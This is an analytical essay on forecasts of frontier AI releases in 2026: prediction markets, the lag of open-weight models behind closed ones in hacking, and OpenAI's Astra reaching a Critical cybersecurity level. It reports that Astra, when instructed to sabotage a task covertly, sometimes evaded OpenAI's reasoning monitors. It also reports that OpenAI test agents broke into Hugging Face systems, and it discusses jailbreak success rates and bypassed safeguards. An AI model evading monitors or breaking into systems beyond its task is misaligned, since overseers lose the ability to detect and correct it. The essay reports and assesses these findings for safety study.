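Kalshi kept the old market open and started another on when Anthropic would publicly release its next Mythos-tier model. This time the rules counted models branded either "Mythos" or "Fable". On 1 September, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations. Hari (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* that the new market paid out that afternoon and the old one did not. Before the announcement, the new market's contract for release before 1 November stood at 89 cents, which gives a very good Brier score of 0.01.

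Four deadlines in the old market, from 15 June to 1 September, had passed without a payout, on about 1.2 million contracts in all. Some traders still repeated June's mistake. The contract for a public Mythos by the end of the year traded as high as 39 cents within an hour of the announcement, then fell as low as 13, presumably once people had read who would get access. It steadied at a bid of 15 cents and an ask of 24 cents.

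Hari explains that range with the calculation that Kalshi's traders had needed in June. If there is an 85% chance of another Mythos-tier model by the end of the year, and a one in four chance that the public version has the Mythos name, the contract is worth about 21 cents. The one in four is a guess, but Hari is clearly right to separate the name from the release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that when the company launched the next version, it was still keeping the name for models that only vetted organisations could use.

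Polymarket also opened a market on the next public Mythos-class model, and its prices followed a similar course to those in the spring. Soon after the market opened, Polymarket's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?* (2026) put the chance of release by 31 August at 63% and by 30 September at 81%. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, one day after the first deadline, so the first forecast scores 0.40 and the second 0.04. By 8 August, the price for release by mid-September was only 40 cents, according to Orrery. On 21 August, eleven days before the release, Orrery's copy showed a contract expiring on 9 September at 45 cents. As in May, traders seem to have read a few quiet weeks as a sign of delay. These prices deserve less weight than the spring ones because the early prices rested on just $492 of trades and the August copies show no recent trades.

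### The government as a source of delay

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). None of the spring forecasts had allowed for this. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government feared that users could get around the safeguards, according to The Next Web (2026). On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for certain trusted partners while Fable 5 stayed offline. That makes sense only if the government was more worried about who used the model than about what the model could do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 would return on 1 July.

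OpenAI dealt with the government before its release rather than after. On 26 June, it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, another High model, and wrote that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (The Next Web, 2026) put the number at about 20. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explained that OpenAI proposed names and the government responded to them. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June telling agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release, but the framework did not yet exist.

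The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 8 July, and OpenAI began the general release the next day, according to Quartz (2026).

The limited stage lasted 13 days. The government may not have caused all of that delay, because Roytburg and Nolan also report that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. OpenAI said, however, that a staggered release was not its preferred method.

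The delay between a crossing and general release now depended on a government as well as a company. The interruptions in June and July were short, 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for Sol, and a forecast with a margin of a month or two would still have been correct despite either one. But forecasters can infer little about how long the next approval might take from two cases in the same few weeks, before any settled procedure existed.

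### When the public got the ability

The bets on release dates covered only Anthropic's models, but another company may already have released a model as strong. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release in late April, about six weeks before Fable 5. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the same expert-level hacking tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. By that measure, the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview within three weeks of Anthropic announcing that it was too dangerous for general release.

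Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the institute's simulated corporate network and in Epoch AI's index of exploit development, so GPT-5.5 appears somewhat weaker on long attacks, though equal on individual hacking tasks.

Manifold's question about a "Mythos Preview-level coding model" came closest to measuring ability. A model from any developer could qualify by matching Mythos Preview on three of five coding benchmarks. But the scores had to appear on the benchmarks' official leaderboards, so a strong enough model could fail to qualify because nobody had submitted its results. On 9 May, with GPT-5.5 already on sale, Manifold still showed only a 2% chance that April was the correct month. The market also measured ordinary programming, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. An exception in the rules covered any Anthropic successor with equal or greater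 capability, which Fable 5 appears to be.

A better question would have named the ability, the test and the kind of access. One example is "On what date will any developer first offer the public, without a waitlist or vetting, a model that scores at least as high as Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's expert hacking tasks?" The answer would have been late April. If the test had been the corporate network instead, GPT-5.5 would have failed, and the answer would have been June at the earliest. The question would also have needed a margin for scores that differ only by chance, and a rule for models that the institute never tests.

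A separate question should cover what the public can do with the model with the safeguards in place. Testers could answer it by running the same tasks through an ordinary customer account. Fable 5 would probably have scored close to zero, because Anthropic found that its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, at least when nobody tried to evade them. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its strongest hacking models only to vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so an ordinary customer may get less from GPT-5.5 than the institute's score suggests.

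The wording should also say how long access has to last. People who bet on Polymarket that the public would get a Mythos-class model by 30 June won, although Fable 5 was offline on 30 June.

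## Predicting open-weight release: how long until anyone can download it, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers reached it only through a service it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control. Defenders therefore want to know how long after the first closed model with a dangerous ability an open-weight model will match it. By 2026 several groups were measuring this open-weight lag, and forecasters were trying to predict when anyone would be able to download a Mythos-class model.

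In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The main danger was that anyone could retrain the model for harmful uses, so OpenAI's researchers tried this themselves before the release. They trained one version to help with biological threats and another to solve capture-the-flag hacking problems. Both still did worse than o3, a closed model from April that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields.

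OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models and found that it might add a little to what they could do in biology. This comparison gives less protection than the first, because if every developer checks only whether its model adds much to existing open models, open models can pass High through a series of small steps.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, later published hacking scores that show how hard it is to measure gpt-oss's lag behind closed models. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Claude Opus 4, a closed model less than three months older, scored 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 led by 66.7% to 42.2%. One could conclude from Cybench that the lag was under three months, and from CVE-Bench that gpt-oss had not caught up with Opus 4.

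### How testers measure the lag

To measure the lag, testers take the strongest open-weight model, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two releases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight models, both from Chinese companies, were GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

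AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks tested skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking codes. AISI has 96 such tasks but used only the 70 that allowed comparisons with older models. It rated 18 of the 70 as suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner, and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience.

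At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on its 32-step simulated corporate network, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gave the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

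From these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. It had earlier found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, and some others were further behind. V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

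CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and combined the results of several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and equal to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

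Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag since January 2026 was only four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate of its own. The two groups tested different models with different benchmarks, and a forecaster can't safely substitute the general lag for the hacking lag.

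| Tester | Open-weight model | Similar closed models | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
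| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the same model can have several lags

The choice of test affects the measured lag most. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that, within days of GLM-5.2's release in June, the security company Semgrep found it roughly as good as Claude Mythos at certain bug-finding tasks. If that were the right test, the lag behind Mythos Preview would have been 70 days.

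CAISI's results for building exploits were very different. CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 40.7% and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%.

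Testers also have to decide how well a model must do to count as a match. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April. If one success is enough, the open-weight lag was less than four months, since Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July. But a standard of reliable success would put K3 well behind. It reached only step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

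Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into the open model. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because it did not try to tune its set-up for them. Attackers could do so, and could also retrain the model, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so an open model's useful ability may keep rising after its release. Even modest changes of set-up affect the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint test with AISI two weeks later.

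AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens, though attackers are more likely to have a fixed amount of money. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs. AISI had already found that larger token budgets improve results on this network, so a comparison at equal cost would probably have given a shorter lag. However, extra runs don't help much if the model always stalls at the same step.

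The lag changes over time and is harder to project after closed models make a sudden jump. On the old trend for closed models, Epoch AI would not have expected Mythos Preview's skill at exploit development until November 2026. If open models had followed that trend four to seven months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Adding the same lag to April 2026 instead gives August to November 2026. This second estimate assumes that open-weight developers will match a jump as quickly as they match ordinary progress. AISI warned in July that its results could not show whether they would.

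There was some reason to think they would not. Chinese developers may train partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so a developer copying Claude would collect few examples of that skill. This might explain why K3 came close to Western models on ordinary benchmarks but was much weaker at exploits.

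### Forecasts of an open-weight Mythos

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said he expected an open-weight equivalent in six to 18 months. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, expected one in about nine months. Both estimates fit the lag of six to ten months that AISI had measured in 2025. Lambert's upper limit also allowed for the possibility that open developers would find this jump harder to copy than earlier progress.

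A third figure, Anthropic's six to 12 months, is easy to misuse because it concerned other companies in general, and a closed model from OpenAI or Google would have satisfied it. GPT-5.5 did so on AISI's expert hacking tasks within three weeks.

The publication Citizen Hacker gave a probability instead, an 85% chance of an open-weight Mythos-class model by the end of 2026. In June, Z.ai's founder expected an open rival to Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). He had inside knowledge of one company's plans but also an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. In August, Epoch AI doubted that the old lag still applied to models of this class, but it gave no new date, so its date error can't be calculated.

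The outcome depends on which of two models was the first to qualify. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, and Moonshot promised to release the weights of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November. Every lag in the table starts from 7 April.

| Forecast | Implied date | If GLM-5.3 qualifies | If only Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | Nearly six weeks before the range | Within the range |
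| Mollick, 9 months | January 2027 | Forecast 4.3 months late | Forecast 2.1 months late |
| Citizen Hacker, 85% | By 31 December 2026 | Yes, Brier score 0.02 | Yes, Brier score 0.02 |
| 2025 lag, 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 | Nearly six weeks before the range | Within the range |
| July 2026 lag, 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | Within the range | Within the range, by a few days |

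The July lag did best, but the comparison is unfair because AISI published it three months after Mythos Preview. By then, the possible dates before July had passed and GLM-5.2 had shown that open developers were catching up. In April, a forecaster who knew only the 2025 figure could reasonably have given the same answer as Mollick.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically in hacking, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable. During that time only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets people use and change them freely (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

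The lag from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August was 143 days, or 4.7 months. Without the safety delay, it would have been 129 days, or 4.2 months. The lag is 80 days if counted from 9 June, when the release of Fable 5 first gave the public access to a Mythos-class model from Anthropic.

These calculations assume that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model in hacking. Anthropic had predicted in April that other models would gain the ability to build complete exploits by themselves. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that "those models have now arrived".

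| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Claude model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Full hijack of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview, 6% | Anthropic |
| Milestones on ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | Mythos 5, 181 | Z.ai |
| The same tasks, in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5, 247 | Z.ai |

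*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out Anthropic's figures, which show very little difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. A gap of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. GLM-5.3's four successes on the hijacking tasks, though few, were a real change, because GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Z.ai's ExploitBench score is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two testers used different set-ups, so their results can't establish a difference of three points.

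GLM-5.3 did less well in Z.ai's comparison with the stronger Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen's report for Reuters. It finished 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more. This fits the earlier pattern in which open models did worst on long attacks. In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though the model still trailed the leaders.

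Epoch AI's estimate is the most serious evidence against treating August as the crossing. On its broad index of hacking, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months before its weights came out, or late January to late February 2026. Those models were still weaker than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on that index. Anthropic's claim was narrower and concerned the ability to build complete exploits without human help. The August date is sound for that ability, which was the main reason for the limited release in April. A forecasting question that required equal performance across many hacking tests would probably have needed a later model.

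### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced that later model on 24 October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot, unusually, described how it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Maier noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were out.

AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its old one. These defences included real-time antivirus software, cryptographically signed traffic and patched machines. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5. On one network, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5, according to AIAIAI.FYI's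 *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

With ten attempts each, the difference between two and three is too small to show which model is better, and one could still be much better than the other. But K3.1 Pro could matter for the forecasts without exactly matching Mythos 5, because Epoch AI had found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. An open model close to Mythos 5 is therefore very probably Mythos-class.

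K3.1 Pro's weights came out about 4.9 months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that its July estimate had "broadly held". If K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview on long attacks, the lag from Mythos Preview in April was 6.9 months. That would put the first matching open-weight release in August for building exploits and in November for attacking a network from start to finish. AISI's July range covers both.

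K3.1 Pro did surprisingly well given that Moonshot had trimmed its hacking ability. This may be because attacking a network depends more on planning and using known weaknesses than on writing difficult new exploits. If so, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write exploits, the skill that had worried people most about Mythos Preview, but left much of its equally useful ability to plan attacks and use known weaknesses.

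### What the release did

Forecasters had treated the arrival of an open-weight Mythos as an important date because they expected it to help attackers. Lambert disputed this in April, claiming that the world would have been "fine" if Mythos itself had been open. When he returned to the question on 6 October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he knew of no serious attack publicly linked to the model. Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

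The argument has some force against people who expected an immediate disaster, but less against those who expected a gradual increase in crime. When a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage in 2025, Anthropic could see the activity on its own service. Nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's computers in that way, and a victim usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote the code. Investigations also take time, and only 39 days had passed.

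Going 39 days without a major attack being publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that the model is not a serious danger. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and an 80% chance that, even if it is, nobody will publicly link a major attack to it within 39 days. After 39 days without such a link, the probability that it is dangerous falls only to 44%. A year without one would be much stronger evidence, provided that investigators had a fair chance of recognising the model's use.

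Anthropic based its case on tests rather than observed attacks. One of its researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision, and the model combined several previously unknown flaws into a working attack. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

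Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. Its main finding is still hard to dismiss, because CAISI had independently found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and Z.ai had been worried enough to delay the weights. The tests do not show how many criminals a lack of exploits had held back. Many succeed with stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from a fairly capable model they can run privately. With no company watching, they could use it to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. On this view, the important date was GLM-5.2's release in June, or even earlier, and the forecasts of an open Mythos were aimed at a threshold that mattered less. Saxe is probably right about ordinary crime, where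 volume and cost matter more than skill. But for well-defended targets, the difference between reaching step 11 and completing the attack is likely to matter a great deal.

Sceptics can also point to GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview on many tests. When Epoch AI discussed this evidence in June, the public had been able to use GPT-5.5 since April without a catastrophe. But this is weak evidence of what would happen with an open-weight model of the same strength, because OpenAI could monitor its customers and block them.

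Using one of these models also requires suitable hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 160 gigabytes, which an expensive desktop computer can hold. K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters and would need about 1.5 terabytes at the same compression, so in practice users have to rent or own a group of specialised machines. A column in Lawfare urges governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Desktop computers are still some way from being able to run K3.1 Pro, but organised criminals and states can already afford the hardware it needs.

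### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Developers' safety delays have had little effect on the lag so far. Z.ai held GLM-5.3's weights back for about 14 days, and Moonshot planned gaps of 11 days between announcement and weights for both K3 and K3.1 Pro. A developer could refuse to publish its weights, but this would delay public access only until another developer released a comparable model. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, K3.1 Pro would have given the public a Mythos-class model about ten weeks later.

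American controls on the export of advanced chips could have a larger effect, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and need chips to train them. Sivesind described GLM-5.2 as the kind of model that the controls were meant to prevent. Its release shows that the controls were not a complete barrier, but they may still have lengthened the lag, since nobody knows how short it would have been without them. Any new restriction would take time to have an effect, because companies can keep using the chips they already have.

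If companies keep their strongest hacking models from the public, competitors have less material for distillation, which may be one reason K3 is weak at exploits. About four weeks after K3's release, Z.ai announced that it had trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking directly. This method requires computing power and good practice environments but no access to a competitor's model, so limited releases may delay open-weight developers less in future than they did in the first half of 2026.

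A government can also change the measured lag without affecting open models. If it delays a closed model's general release by three months, the lag counted from general release becomes three months shorter. Defenders outside the limited release would then have less time with the closed model before attackers had an open one. The Lawfare column calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for putting tighter security in government and business first. The measured lags support this emphasis on defence, since four to seven months is a short time to replace old systems. Delay can still help, because defenders can fix many flaws in a few extra months. Companies in Anthropic's limited release had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws.

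### Open-weight models and biology

There is much less evidence about the lag in biology. AISI warned against applying its hacking results to other fields. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to answer sensitive biological questions but did not check whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models but far more than American ones, and in greater detail.

General science tests give a rough idea of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, but most leading models now score about 90%, so the test barely distinguishes them. On FrontierScience, a harder test with problems from science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Neither test measures the practical laboratory knowledge that matters most for weapons.

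CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which is a better clue. Epoch AI had judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet OpenAI's High threshold in biology. If skill in biology keeps pace with overall ability, an open-weight model reached High by June 2026, about 11 months after OpenAI first treated a closed model as High. That assumption is very uncertain, because a developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data or train less on it. But a company that followed OpenAI's precautionary rule would have found it hard to rule out High for GLM-5.2.

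The most relevant evidence on the consequences of an open-weight release is still Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, because its participants used models with the safety classifiers turned off, which is close to what such a release would give them. The trial found no clear benefit, so an open-weight model as strong as the models of mid-2025 might give complete beginners little practical help. The trial is a weaker guide to GLM-5.2 and its successors, which may not make the mistakes that held those participants back.

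## The highest thresholds in cybersecurity and biology, 2025 to 2026

Most of the forecasts so far concerned serious help with known kinds of harm. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CBRN-4 cover more dangerous capabilities. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity can break into many well-defended systems by itself, and the top biology thresholds at both companies centre on weapons that do not exist yet. Very few people forecast when a model would reach these levels, and most of their dates fell in 2027. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. By November, neither company had announced that a model had reached its top biology threshold.

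### Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity

On 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that Astra might meet the Critical threshold and that it could not rule this out. It based this conclusion on a few days of test results and experts' assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

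The most convincing evidence comes from two long tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, some standard tools, and the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core). They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra, which could direct up to 64 subordinate agents, broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it broke into the public version 12 hours later. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

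Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on tests with a fixed set of tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Break-ins to software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

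Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the benchmark's old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

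Still, the evidence only partly fits OpenAI's definition. A Critical model can exploit "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests showed success against two. Irregular found that Astra could discover serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A company that read the definition more strictly could have classified the same model as an unusually strong High. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, which brought the announcement forward.

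### Nearly eight months early

A copy of the Metaculus page from 16 November 2025 shows that one forecaster had predicted OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity, with a forecast date of 23 April 2027. That was 234 days after OpenAI stated that Astra met the threshold, and 259 days after its earlier statement that it could not rule this out.

Of the 234 days by which the Critical forecast was late, 74 came from the same person's forecast for High, which was also late. The other 160 came from overestimating the gap between the two levels. The forecaster expected 368 days between High and Critical, but only 208 passed between the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and the announcement of 1 September. Mowshowitz had suspected in 2023 that High and Critical were close together, and he was right about cybersecurity.

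The jump in spring 2026 is a likely reason for the miss. Epoch AI had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits, which is close to the size of the miss. A forecaster who extended the 2025 trend perfectly could easily have been this late.

### Why Critical did not mean unreleased

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, two days after designating it Critical and 27 days after first raising the possibility. A forecaster might well have expected the designation to prevent release. In December 2025, Axios described Critical as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly". This fairly summarized how most people had understood OpenAI's 2023 rules, but OpenAI had replaced those rules eight months before the article.

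The current framework allows OpenAI to release a model designated Critical, but requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. If the public got such a model within three months of the announcement, a forecast that had given this a 10% chance would have a Brier score of 0.81. The error would have come from misunderstanding the rule rather than misjudging AI.

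In its August notice, OpenAI also strongly hinted that it would release Astra. It called Astra an upcoming model and was testing safeguards to make them "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". OpenAI controlled this decision, as Anthropic did when it promised in May to release a Mythos-class model within weeks.

The safeguards also changed what a release gave people. Approved defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, a form of access with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI compared how often Astra completed security tasks under each kind of access:

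| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated only High, completed 5% of the exploit-writing tasks under standard access. An ordinary customer who asked openly for an exploit was therefore less likely to get one from Astra, the Critical model, than from its weaker predecessor. Daybreak Blue also limits Astra, which completed only 3.5% of a set of unrestricted hacking requests there. So a forecast that the public would not get Critical hacking ability was nearly right, even though Astra itself was released to the public.

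### Whether OpenAI should have released it

OpenAI argues that good enough safeguards can make even a Critical model acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra much more resistant than Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of hacking jailbreaks, and Sol refused 59%. Separate classifiers check what gets past the model, and four outside firms hired to break the whole system found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's standard for a serious one. OpenAI also wants defenders to find flaws before attackers do. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one as strong as Astra would be available for anyone to download sometime between January and April 2027, so each month of delay in releasing Astra would have shortened the defenders' head start.

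Much of the case against the release comes from OpenAI's own system card. It reports a refusal rate of 91.5%, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent and the classifiers would stop many of them, so the true risk is lower. Still, OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI fixed those, but others probably remain.

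Astra also made monitoring harder. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra could control that text much better than Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a task without being caught, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Britain's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, though the institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could do so. OpenAI replied that nearly all of this came from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that without such instructions Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

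OpenAI also made the decision itself, with an internal group recommending the release and the company's leaders approving it. The full report on the safeguards is private, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust, though there may be good reasons to hide details that would help attackers.

The release seems defensible as far as ordinary misuse is concerned, because OpenAI had several barriers against it and tested them hard. There is weaker evidence that its safeguards would stop a patient expert, or stop the model itself from acting without permission. Keeping Astra private would not have solved that last problem. Mowshowitz had warned in 2023 that a model could be dangerous while still in training, and OpenAI soon had an example when, during a hacking test, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but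 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run for a later version of Astra until 28 August.

### A timeline for new biological weapons

Forecasts of the top biology threshold had less to go on. Alvin Ånestrand's 2025 review, *AI and Biological Risk*, is the most detailed attempt. It divides the help that a model might give by who receives it and whether the weapon is already known:

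| Help from a model | Median date | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, known weapons | Already passed in 2025 | None |
| Novices, known weapons | Late 2025 | High and CBRN-3 |
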